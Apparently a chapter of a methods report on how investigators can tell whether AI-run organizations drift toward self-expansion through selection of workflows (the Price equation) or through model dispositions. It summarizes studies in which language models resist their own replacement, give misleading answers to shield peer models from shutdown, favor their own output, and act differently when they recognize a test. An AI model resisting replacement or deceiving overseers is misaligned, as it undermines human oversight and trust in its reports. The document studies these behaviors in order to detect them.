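The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an early case that selection favors AIs in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry summarizes it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Hendrycks holds that competition among AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will come to favor AIs over people.

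Boudry and Friederich (2025) object in *The Selfish Machine* that meeting the basic conditions for selection doesn't determine which traits will spread. People have bred dogs for obedience by deciding which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because companies, regulators and customers choose systems that are helpful and compliant. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if AIs "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete in the wild. Such AIs, they say, could be gravely dangerous.

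Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They are much less confident that breeders will stay in control. Farmers select for traits such as fur color, which don't affect how easy an animal is to manage, whereas developers select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which may. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms and attackers may select later versions for engagement or offensive capability.

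Boudry replies that decades of selection for playing strength have not made chess programs any harder to control. He compares many users with the thousands of people who bred dogs for different purposes, and argues that harmful traits bred by bad actors still reflect what those people wanted. The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

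Boudry summarized his objections in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where *Evolvable AI* had appeared. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but argued that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

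In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia. He adds that a language model's deceptive text doesn't serve the model's interests, because the model has none. On his account, something has interests only if its own future copying depends on the outcome, as a gene's does.

Most of this dispute concerns AI in the wider world, but an investigator can apply both sides' reasoning inside one organization. A workflow passes Boudry's test for having interests if the organization copies it more often because it expands things, but the model that runs it may not pass. His reassurance that breeders get what they want is less convincing here. The researchers wrote the rules of Pilgrim's token market and controlled all the copying, yet the market produced agents that were wrong 90% of the time, which served no one's purpose. Breeders get the trait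 their criterion rewards, along with whatever traits accompany it. A self-favoring pattern can therefore develop under a criterion that a manager wrote and an executive approved, even if no AI replicates in the wild.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They also argue that an assessment should cover the agent system around a model as well as the model itself. For a single organization, answering two questions would accomplish much of this.

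### Who controls copying, and what does the criterion reward?

The person named in an approval field may not control copying. If a manager approves 400 new workflows a day, the scripts or agents that propose them are in control. The investigator can sample approvals and check what the reviewer saw. A reviewer who saw a workflow's accuracy and cost, but not how it settles unaddressed decisions, could not have selected against a high lean. The investigator can also count how often reviewers refused a copy and check whether the refused copies had a higher lean than the accepted ones.

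The second question is whether the criterion rewards expansion or service to the principal. The criterion's wording can mislead, because many measures of service grow with resources. A workflow that closes 500 cases a month with ten instances looks better than one that closes 300 with five, although the smaller one closes more cases per instance. It is more reliable to compare workflows that provide equally good service. Suppose that, among workflows with similar accuracy and cost per case, those with a high lean left an average of 2.1 copies over six months and those with a low lean left 1.0. Then the organization was rewarding expansion, or something that accompanies it, whatever its stated policy.

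Together the answers indicate how seriously to take selection as an explanation:

| Who controls copying | Criterion rewards service | Criterion rewards expansion |
|---|---|---|
| People who see how each workflow settles unaddressed decisions | Selection is an unlikely cause | Selection is a possible cause, and the reviewers may be able to say why they accepted it |
| Scripts, agents or reviewers who don't see this | Selection is a possible cause if a high lean accompanies good service | Selection is a likely cause if the workflows differ enough in lean |

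The answers may differ for workflows, budgets and stored memories, so the investigator should place each of them in the table separately.

Sometimes high-lean workflows instead leave fewer copies than low-lean ones of the same quality, which means selection on workflows is working against the pattern. If average lean is still rising, something else must be raising it faster than selection reduces it, such as a new model or agents that make each template more expansive when they rewrite it. The investigator can test whether rewriting raises lean by running a neutral condition in a sandbox. The same agents rewrite a set of templates several times, a random draw decides which versions to keep, and the investigator measures lean after each round.

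## Calculating how much of the shift came from selection

An organization's average lean can rise because the mix of decisions it faces has changed, even if it settles each kind of decision as before. An investigator should check for this before looking for selection. Suppose an organization approves 70% of license renewals and 30% of requests for extra instances. In January it handled 400 renewals and 600 requests, so it settled 46% of them in its own favor. In July it handled 600 renewals and 400 requests, and it settled 54% that way. Because neither approval rate changed, applying July's rates to January's mix gives 46% again, so the whole 8-point rise came from the mix.

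### The gap in Berkeley's admissions

The same effect once made a university look as if it discriminated against women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If it had admitted men and women at the same rate, 277 more women would have got in.

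Faculty in each department made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Only four of the 85 departments they could test had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

Most of the gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants of both sexes. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. One receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each group. The other receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each group. Together, the departments admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

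To remove this effect, Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there. The results added up to 1,433 expected admissions, slightly fewer than the 1,493 women actually admitted. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook excerpt by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), makes a similar adjustment for the six largest departments. Weighting the departments the same way for both sexes gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

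An investigator can do this with decisions by multiplying January's rate of expansion for each kind of decision by the number of such decisions in July, then comparing the total with the number of expansions in July's log. Opposite changes can cancel out in the total, so each kind of decision is worth checking separately too. If one of the invented departments favored men by 50 places and the other favored women by 50, the adjusted figure for the university would be zero.

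A change in the mix of decisions can also result from bias. Bickel and colleagues suggest that earlier schooling had steered women toward crowded fields, which would be a disadvantage even if every admissions committee was fair. In an AI-run organization, agents create many of the decisions they later make. If renewals doubled because the workflows had bought twice as many licenses, adjusting for the number of renewals would remove part of the pattern the investigator is trying to explain. It is safer to adjust for factors that come from outside the organization, such as the number of claims customers file.

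A country with more old people can have a higher death rate than another country even if the risk at every age is the same in both. Demographers therefore separate the effect of the age mix from the effect of the risk at each age. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that their method shares its algebra with the Price equation. Both divide a change in an average into a part due to a changed mix and a part due to changes in the things being mixed. This report applies the Price equation to a mix of workflows.

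### The Price equation

Price (1970) derived the equation for gene frequencies but pointed out that it also applies outside genetics. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to finish a course, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish.

For workflows, the equation is:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

- z is a workflow's lean in the earlier log. The investigator should measure every workflow on the same mix of decisions, for the reason that Berkeley illustrates. z̄ is the average lean, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between the two logs.
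- w is the number of versions of the workflow in the later log, including the original if it is still in use. A dropped workflow has a w of 0, a kept one has 1, and one that the organization kept and duplicated has 2. w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the difference in lean between a workflow and its later versions. If there are several versions, use their average.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and lean. To calculate it, multiply each workflow's w − w̄ by its z − z̄, then average the products. It is positive when workflows with a higher lean leave more copies.
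- E(w × Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all the workflows in the earlier log.

Dividing the covariance by w̄ gives the part of the shift due to selection, and dividing E(w × Δz) by w̄ gives the part due to change during transmission.

The proof starts with the average lean in the later log. Each workflow in the earlier log contributes w versions to the later one, and those versions have an average lean of z + Δz, so the later average is E(w × (z + Δz)) ÷ w̄. Subtracting z̄ gives the change in the average. Multiplying that change by w̄ gives E(w × z) − w̄ × z̄ + E(w × Δz), where the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

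Because the equation follows from definitions, it holds for any complete pair of logs, whatever rule the organization uses to copy workflows. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is useful information for someone learning what the game is. An investigator can use the equation to divide a past shift into its parts, but forecasting the next shift requires further assumptions.

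### A hundred workflows

Suppose an organization has 100 workflows in January. Half have a lean of 0.3 and half have a lean of 0.7, so the average is 0.50. By July, it has dropped ten low-lean workflows and duplicated ten high-lean ones.

| Workflows in January | Lean (z) | Versions in July (w) | (w − w̄) × (z − z̄) for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
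| 10 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 |

There are still 100 workflows, so w̄ is 1. The products in the last column add up to 4 across all the workflows, and dividing by 100 gives a covariance of 0.04. With selection alone, the average lean in July would be 0.54.

If every surviving workflow and copy also leans 0.01 further toward expansion than its original did, perhaps because an agent reworded them all, then E(w × Δz) is 0.01. July's average is then 0.55, and selection accounts for 80% of the shift.

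If the organization keeps dropping a fifth of the low-lean workflows and duplicating a fifth of the high-lean ones each round, selection alone raises the average lean to about 0.58 after two rounds and 0.65 after five. The gains shrink from 0.04 in the first round to about 0.02 in the fifth. The average again cannot exceed the highest original lean, which is 0.7 here.

Price noted that the covariance equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to the number of copies against the trait, so the gains shrink as the workflows become more alike. In the first round the variance is 0.04 and the slope is 1, so a workflow whose lean is 0.4 higher leaves 0.4 more copies on average. By the end of the fifth round, 88% of the workflows have a lean of 0.7 and the variance is below 0.02. Gardner adds that the line doesn't have to fit the individual workflows well,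 because the product is exact even if the true relationship is curved.

Harré gives a version of the equation that splits selection by level, as the sum of a covariance between groups and the average covariance within groups. Suppose the 100 workflows belong to two teams of 50, with 30 high-lean workflows in Team A and 20 in Team B. Suppose also that all ten duplications took place in Team A and all ten deletions in Team B. Then only 0.008 of the 0.04 came from Team A growing while Team B shrank. The other 0.032 came from choices among workflows inside the teams, so an investigator who studied only how the organization divides resources between teams would miss most of the selection.

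*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* divides the total differently, calculating the covariance from the lean of the later versions instead of the originals. The two methods agree when every workflow shifts by the same amount. They differ if, for instance, the extra 0.01 comes entirely from the ten new duplicates, which lean 0.8 while everything else stays the same. The equation above still assigns 0.04 to selection and 0.01 to transmission change, while the other method assigns 0.045 and 0.005 if we treat the dropped workflows as unchanged. Investigators should say which method they used and be wary of a conclusion that depends on the choice.

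### Could it have been luck?

If an organization drops and duplicates workflows without regard to their lean, the covariance will still be slightly above or below zero by chance. To estimate how large it could be, the investigator can shuffle the column of copy counts, leaving the leans in place, and recalculate the covariance. Repeating both steps several thousand times shows the range that chance produces.

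For the 100 workflows, the shuffled covariances average zero and have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.04 ÷ 99), or about 0.009, where 0.2 is the variance of the copy counts and 0.04 is the variance of the leans. The observed covariance of 0.04 is more than four standard deviations from zero, and only about one shuffle in a million would reach it.

The shuffle has to match the way the organization makes its choices. Suppose the 100 workflows came in ten sets of ten, each with a uniform lean, and the organization dropped one low-lean set and duplicated one high-lean set. The covariance is still 0.04, but it reflects two choices instead of twenty. Shuffling whole sets gives 0.04 about 28% of the time, so luck would be a reasonable explanation. Pilgrim and colleagues had a similar problem in their simulated market, where copying made the agents within a run resemble one another, so they treated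 each run, rather than each agent, as a single data point.

Searching through many units also makes an extreme result more likely. At Berkeley, the result for the department with the strongest apparent bias against women would occur by chance 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues had looked at 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would have a result that extreme by chance was about 57 in 1,000. An investigator who calculates a covariance for each of 85 teams and reports the largest should make the same correction.

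The investigator calculates the selection term from actual copies, so it includes luck in which workflows survive. Gardner removes the luck by using each unit's expected number of copies, averaged over all possible outcomes. A log doesn't contain these expected numbers, so in practice the investigator has to use the shuffle to check whether luck is a plausible alternative explanation.

Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, used the Price equation to separate selection from other causes of change in the rules of 14,859 online communities that play Minecraft. Each community runs on a server, and its administrators set rules by installing small programs called plugins. Zhong and colleagues found strong selection for rules about administration and sharing information, while other forces made administrative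 rules less common.

Their study is one of the few to apply the equation to the rules of real groups, so it is a close precedent for workflows. But they call the covariance "selective" and everything else "stochastic", a word that usually means random. In an AI-run organization, the remainder could be far from random. If an agent makes each template it rewrites slightly more expansive, the effect is systematic, and all of it counts as transmission change. A neutral condition like Pilgrim's would help measure that effect.

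### New and closed workflows

Closed workflows need no special treatment if they stay in the log, because the covariance already includes them with w = 0. But if one script deletes workflows and another process copies them, the investigator may want to know how much each contributed to the shift.

Economists have a similar problem with productivity. An industry's average productivity can rise because factories improve, better ones grow, poor ones close or good ones open. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan separated these effects by comparing factories with the industry's starting average. The same comparison works for the 100 workflows. The ten that closed were a tenth of the total and had a lean 0.2 below the starting average, so closing them added 0.02 to the shift. The ten duplicates added the other 0.02 of selection's share.

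A workflow that an agent wrote from scratch has no original in the earlier log, so it needs a separate term. Suppose agents had also written 25 such workflows by July, with an average lean of 0.65. The organization would then have 125 workflows and an average lean of 0.57 instead of 0.55. The new workflows are a fifth of the total and lean 0.10 further toward expansion than the rest, so they contributed 0.02 to the shift. The economists' method compares them with January's average of 0.50 instead, which raises their contribution to 0.03 and lowers that of all the older workflows from 0.05 to 0.04. Both results are correct because the two methods answer slightly different questions.

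It can be hard to establish that an agent wrote a workflow from scratch. An agent that retrieved six templates before writing a seventh may have copied their lean without copying their wording. If the lean of new workflows closely follows the lean of whatever the agent had just read, it makes more sense to treat those workflows as copies.

Some workflows combine two originals, as Renewals C did in the log described earlier. Gardner's derivation assigns each offspring to one parent, but he notes that it extends to sexual reproduction if one counts gametes (eggs and sperm) instead of whole organisms. An investigator can similarly credit each original with half a copy. If Renewals C has a lean of 0.5 and its originals had leans of 0.7 and 0.3, the lean falls by 0.2 in one half-copy and rises by 0.2 in the other. These changes cancel, so combining the two workflows caused no net transmission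 change.

Counting each workflow once may also be the wrong choice, since one may make 400 decisions a month and another only four. Gardner's version allows for weights. If each workflow is weighted by its number of decisions, w is the factor by which that number grows, so a workflow that goes from 100 decisions a month to 300 has a w of 3 even if nobody copied it. Weighting by decisions is usually better for measuring how the organization's decisions have changed. Counting each workflow once is better for tracing what a deletion script or template search did.

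### Traits that spread together

A positive covariance shows that high-lean workflows left more copies, but their lean may have had no effect on how many. Here is another set of 100 workflows, in which the organization favors the busy ones:

| Workflows | Number in January | Versions in July | Versions per workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lean, busy | 40 | 48 | 1.2 |
| High lean, idle | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
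| Low lean, busy | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Low lean, idle | 40 | 32 | 0.8 |

High-lean workflows left an average of 1.12 versions and low-lean ones 0.88. If the leans are again 0.7 and 0.3, selection raised the average lean by 0.024. But within both the busy and the idle groups, lean made no difference to how many versions a workflow left, so selection raised it only because it was correlated with being busy.

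A table is enough for two traits, but with six the investigator needs a multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set out this approach in a 1983 paper that Pilgrim and colleagues cite for the idea of correlated traits. The investigator regresses the number of copies on lean, activity, speed, ratings and anything else that might affect survival. For the workflows in the table, the regression gives 0.4 additional copies for being busy and none for lean. Lean still rises by 0.024, but the regression suggests that the rise came from the rule about activity.

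The result depends on which traits the investigator measured. If the regression left out activity, lean would appear to add 0.24 copies. If an unmeasured trait, such as the seniority of the team that owns a workflow, drives both activity and survival, the estimated effect of activity would include the effect of seniority.

The effects of closely correlated traits are also hard to separate. In the table, we can separate lean from busyness only by using the ten workflows that are high-lean but idle and the ten that are low-lean but busy. When two traits are as closely correlated as accuracy and token use were in Pilgrim's market, a regression needs about three times as many agents to estimate either trait's effect as precisely as it could if the two were uncorrelated.

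Holding activity constant causes a more serious problem if lean itself creates activity, as when a second review team's reports create work for other agents. The regression would correctly show that lean makes no difference between two equally busy workflows, but lean may still help a workflow survive by making it busier. To check for this, the investigator can look at past edits to a workflow's lean. If activity rose soon afterward, and didn't rise in similar workflows that nobody edited, lean probably causes at least some of the activity.

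### What selection's share leaves open

Frank stresses that this kind of algebra only describes a change. To call one part of the change a cause, we have to specify a comparison, such as the same organization with a different retention rule.

The main danger in interpreting a self-favoring pattern is reading "80% selection" as "80% innocent". The covariance would be 0.04 whether a cleanup script deleted ten idle workflows and a search tool ranked ten busy ones highly, or an AI manager disposed toward growth read all 100 workflows and picked the most expansive to duplicate. Both are selection, because both change which workflows survive, but in the second case a model's disposition drives the selection. The reason column in the log helps to distinguish the two cases.

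Transmission change also combines different causes, which may include a new model, an agent's rewording, or a person's edit to a shared template. The dates in the log help separate their effects.

The calculation also covers only changes after the first log. If an even-handed decision-maker would have had a lean of 0.40 in January, the organization's lean of 0.50 was already 0.10 higher, and dividing up the later rise to 0.55 does not explain how that gap arose.

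Missing rows are more damaging because they can change the answer without any sign of a problem. Zhong and colleagues began with data on 370,000 Minecraft servers. They excluded about 70,000 that had lasted less than a month, along with many others that were disconnected or had incomplete records. They acknowledge this limitation. Selection against bad rules may have been strongest among the short-lived servers they excluded.

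If the log of the 100 workflows omits the ten that the organization dropped, January's average appears to be 0.522 instead of 0.50, and selection appears to have added only 0.018. An investigator who knows from an old report that the true average rose from 0.50 to 0.55 would then attribute 36% of the rise to selection, instead of 80%. The investigator would attribute the other 64% to a change in how the workflows behave, and might replace a model that had contributed at most 0.01.

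## Testing the models apart from the workflows they inherited

An investigator can use the Price equation to attribute part of a shift to changes between originals and copies, but not to tell whether the model caused those changes. That requires testing the model's own disposition. The most direct test is a beneficiary swap, in which the investigator gives the model the same decision several times and changes only who benefits.

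Suppose a model is deciding whether to keep a second review team after a backlog has cleared. In one version, the team consists of instances of the same model. In other versions, it consists of another company's model, human employees, or a contractor's staff. If the model keeps its own instances in 62% of cases and the contractor's staff in 50%, the 12-point difference measures how far it favors its own instances. If it keeps every kind of team in about 62% of cases, it may simply be reluctant to close teams. That reluctance could still produce a self-favoring pattern, because most of the teams an organization considers closing are its own.

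The test only compares the model's answers with one another, so the investigator doesn't need to know how many teams an even-handed decision-maker would keep. But the swap must not change anything else that could affect the decision. Dismissing employees involves severance pay and ending a contract may involve a penalty, so every version of the scenario should state the same cost of closing a team. Each version also needs a fresh session, or the model may detect the comparison and make its answers match.

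### One upgrade decision in two roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, built a test of this kind with 1,000 software-upgrade scenarios. Each scenario gives benchmark scores for a model in use and for a candidate replacement, which is better by up to 5 percentage points on average. The tested model decides whether to upgrade, once in the role of the model in use and once in the role of the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old model when it is the old model, and installing the new one when it is the new one. A model that rejects every small upgrade out of caution would score zero, as would one that eagerly accepts them all.

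Across 23 models, the rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning. Even a rate in the twenties can be meaningful, although a model that answered at random would score 25%. Random answers would just as often produce the opposite reversal, in which the model votes against its own side in both roles, and Migliarini and colleagues describe that outcome as extremely rare.

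The researchers also asked each model to decide as an outsider comparing two other systems. When the candidate was only slightly better, the outsider often kept the old system too, so rejecting a small upgrade is not in itself a sign of bias. The decisions models made as the candidate tended to match those they made as an outsider. In the models with the highest rates of inconsistency, the decisions made as the system in use matched the outsider's only weakly or ran against them. The inconsistency therefore came mostly from resisting replacement, and much less from candidates overselling themselves. A neutral version is worth adding to any beneficiary swap because it shows which of the other versions departs from a neutral judgment.

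A low rate of self-favoring can be misleading. In a further test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced at least half the time for nearly every challenger, including some with weaker scores. Its low rate may reflect deference to whoever proposes a change. In an AI-run organization, a model like that might approve any request from another agent for more instances, and the organization would grow without the model favoring itself.

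The wording of the prompt had large effects. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the prompt described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and to 48.3% when it told the model to put the company's utility before its personal interests. With extended reasoning, the rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when the prompt mentioned that this was an evaluation. This drop could mean that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, but this version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so the drop could also be noise. Investigators can make a test harder to recognize by using cases from the organization's own log, in their usual format, instead of inventing dilemmas about shutdown.

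### Preferences that follow an assigned identity

In the upgrade test, the prompt assigned the model a side. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments, with about 41,000 queries, on how much depends on that assignment. The basic task gives a model a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asks it to write one of two model names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o answered in its own favor for 98% of the words when the other name was Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, the figure was 53%, about what chance would produce.

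Lehr and colleagues suspected that the model, when reached through the programming interface, did not know which model it was. When they added a line to its instructions saying it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 94%. When they told it that it was Gemini, it gave the favorable answers to Gemini almost every time. They got similar results with "Kingo", a model they had made up, so the preference cannot depend on what a model has learned about a familiar name.

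The assigned identity also affected advice on business decisions, though much less. GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software on a 7-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave an average of 5.74 to a version that ran on GPT and 5.62 to one that ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them averages of 5.60 and 5.88. Lehr and colleagues made 24 such comparisons, involving job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. In 20 of them, the ratings significantly favored the option that matched the assigned identity. Most of the differences were below a quarter of a point.

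The model may only have been playing the part it had been given. When Lehr and colleagues added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the preference barely weakened. This is evidence against the role-playing explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model playing a loyal ChatGPT might keep doing so after being asked to be fair.

The workflow may determine which party a model favors. A prompt that begins "You are the operations department of Northgate Claims" assigns the model a side. If the model tends to favor whichever side it is on, that tendency is a disposition of the model, but an editable line of the prompt determines which party benefits. An investigator should therefore run the beneficiary swap both with and without that line.

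Newer models may behave differently. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write plans for defending computer networks, then asked all four to rate the plans. They switched the names on the plans so that each judge saw its own name on a plan that a different model had written. Compared with ratings of the same plans without names, a judge's own name changed the score by an average of 0.0 on a six-point scale. The averages for individual judges ranged from +0.33 for ChatGPT to −0.26 for Gemini.

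This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. Malacaria and Zhang's prompt addressed every judge as a cybersecurity expert and didn't say which model it was, and a judge that didn't recognize the name as its own would have no reason to favor it. Other labels mattered a great deal. When Malacaria and Zhang labeled a deliberately poor plan "optimal", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. If an organization's template library marks some workflows as "recommended", an investigator should remove those labels before testing what a model prefers.

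### A shared taste or a preference for one's own

Models often choose between pieces of writing, such as an internal team's plan and a supplier's bid. If a model prefers a plan it wrote to a bid a person wrote, it might be favoring its own work or model-written text in general.

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito et al., 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, provides data that can help distinguish these explanations. Five models wrote their own versions of human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose between a human version and a model's version, seeing each pair in both orders. On products, every model chose the model-written text more often than human judges did. For example, the models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

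Every model judged its own text and the text of the other four, so the results form a five-by-five table for each kind of item. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed the tables to see whether models favored their own text in particular. The re-analysis uses this equation:

y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + γ[i = j] + e<sub>ij</sub>

- y<sub>ij</sub> is the share of trials in which model j chose model i's text over the human text, and μ is the overall average.
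- a<sub>i</sub> is the generator effect, which is how attractive model i's text is to all the models.
- b<sub>j</sub> is the selector effect, which is how much model j likes model-written text in general.
- γ is the own-model premium. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise.
- e<sub>ij</sub> is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In a complete table, γ is the average of the five cells in which a model judges itself, minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so the premium was 0.013.

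The premium was 0.019, or about 2 percentage points, over all three tables and 21,828 valid trials. To see whether chance could explain it, Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as "self" for each generator, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. The 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.046. The evidence was strongest for films, with a premium of 0.054 and a p-value of 0.07.

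This result does not rule out a small premium. In Żatuchin's simulations, the pooled test detected a premium of 5 points 97% of the time and one of 3.4 points 80% of the time, but it would often miss one of 2 or 3 points. Even a premium at the top of the interval would be small compared with the effect of the models' shared taste, which separated them from people by 26 to 59 points on products. A shared taste can matter a great deal in an organization because it acts as a retention rule wherever models decide which texts to keep.

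The re-analysis also shows that extra trials can add less information than they appear to. A regression that treated each item's result as separate evidence put the pooled premium almost four standard errors from zero, but this overstated its significance because the cells of the tables varied far more than that method assumes. An investigator who wants more precision should add models to the table before adding trials. Żatuchin calculates that eight models with 200 trials per cell do about as well as five models with 3,000. An organization that runs only two models can still include others in the test.

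The result calls for caution. The five models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, none of which is close to current systems. The re-analysis is a single-author preprint. Its author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on the company's business. The underlying counts are public, so anyone can recompute the figures.

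Other data do show models favoring their own output. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can process images write captions for 4,500 pictures, then had each model score all the captions. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall, all 12 models scored their own captions relatively high, and some also favored models from the same family. The paper reports the preference in standard deviations, so we can't tell how many decisions it would change.

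Żatuchin also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's. This evidence suggests that only some models favor their own output, and only on some tasks, so a published average is a poor substitute for testing the models the organization uses.

### Models that protect other models

When an organization considers retiring a subsystem or closing surplus instances, the deciding model may have to judge models it has worked with. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026, ICML) tested how eight models treat another model that faces shutdown. To protect it, all eight sometimes acted against their instructions, for example by giving misleading answers. Nobody had asked them to protect it, and they knew only about past interactions with it. They protected cooperative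 partners more often, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected some uncooperative ones.

If a reviewing model in an AI-run organization inflated a failing agent's score, the agent would stay in operation and the log would list good performance as the reason. The Price equation would not reveal the inflation. To detect it, the investigator would have to re-score a sample of the reviewed work independently.

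An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the eight models and found effects in the same direction as the original study in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The replication also replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, keeping the history of working together the same. In the four models tested, the rates of misconduct did not differ significantly between the two versions, so these models showed no sign of a special loyalty to AI. They may have been reluctant to cause any colleague's removal, or had some other reason to protect both.

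However, the replication could have missed a modest difference. With 50 runs in each version and rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference is about 20 percentage points. Like the original study, the replication also relied on another language model to score some of the behavior.

The instructions in shutdown scenarios may also conflict. Migliarini and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this criticism of an earlier report that AI agents resist being shut down. If an agent is told to finish a task and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, its choice may show only which instruction it prioritized. Investigators writing test cases should check that a careful person could follow all the instructions at once.

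### Running old and retained workflows with two models

Testing a model without its workflow shows what the model tends to do by itself, but not how much of the organization's pattern it explains, because the model normally works from inherited prompts, notes and defaults. A crossed design measures both influences together by running old and retained workflows with each of two models.

The old workflows should be a sample of everything in the earlier log, including the ones the organization later dropped. The retained workflows are those in use now, in their current form. All of them get the same set of unaddressed decisions in a sandbox, where no real license or instance is at stake. Stored notes and memories stay with their workflow, because they are part of what it passes on. Suppose the average leans are as follows:

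| | Old workflows | Retained workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 64% |
| Model B | 51% | 65% |

The retained workflows lean 14 points further toward expansion than the old ones, whichever model runs them. Switching models changes the lean by 1 point with either set of workflows. An organization that replaced model A with model B would pay for the switch, and its lean would go from 64% to 65%.

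The result could also have come out the other way:

| | Old workflows | Retained workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 51% |
| Model B | 64% | 65% |

Here, the model accounts for 14 points and the workflow for 1. If the organization switched from model A to model B between the two logs, the switch accounts for nearly all of the shift, and restoring the old workflows would reverse almost none of it.

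An interaction means that the effect of the workflows depends on which model runs them. Suppose the lean is 50% with model A and 51% with model B under the old workflows, and 52% and 65% under the retained ones. The retained workflows add 2 points with A and 14 with B, so the interaction is 12 points. This could happen if a retained template tells the agent to "secure adequate capacity", and model A requests enough for the current workload while model B adds a large reserve. Neither the template nor model B would shift the lean much without the other, so the 14 points can't be meaningfully divided between them. Either rewriting the instruction or using model A might solve the problem.

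Interactions are harder to measure than the separate effects. With 400 independent decisions in each cell, the margin of error is about 5 points for the workflow effect, averaged over both models, and about 10 points for the interaction. The 14-point workflow effect in the first table would be clear and the 1-point model effect would be indistinguishable from zero, but a 12-point interaction would be barely detectable. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many decisions. Decisions from the same workflow also resemble one another, so the true margins will be wider, and it is better to spread the decisions across many workflows.

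The design compares models only with each other, so it can miss a disposition they share. If an even-handed decision-maker would expand in 40% of these cases, both models in the first table could differ from that rate by about 10 points, and the table would still show a model effect of 1. This is a realistic possibility because all five of Laurito's models strongly preferred model-written text. Choosing a second model from a different developer helps somewhat, but adding a beneficiary swap to each cell helps more because it can reveal a shared preference.

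A workflow effect of 14 points could come from selection or from rewriting, and the Price equation can separate the two. If an agent made the workflows more expansive while rewriting them, the effect may partly reflect the disposition of the model behind that agent, even though the table seems to show no bias in the models. This is because the agent's wording stays in the template whichever model runs it later.

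### Why a well-behaved model does not prove selection

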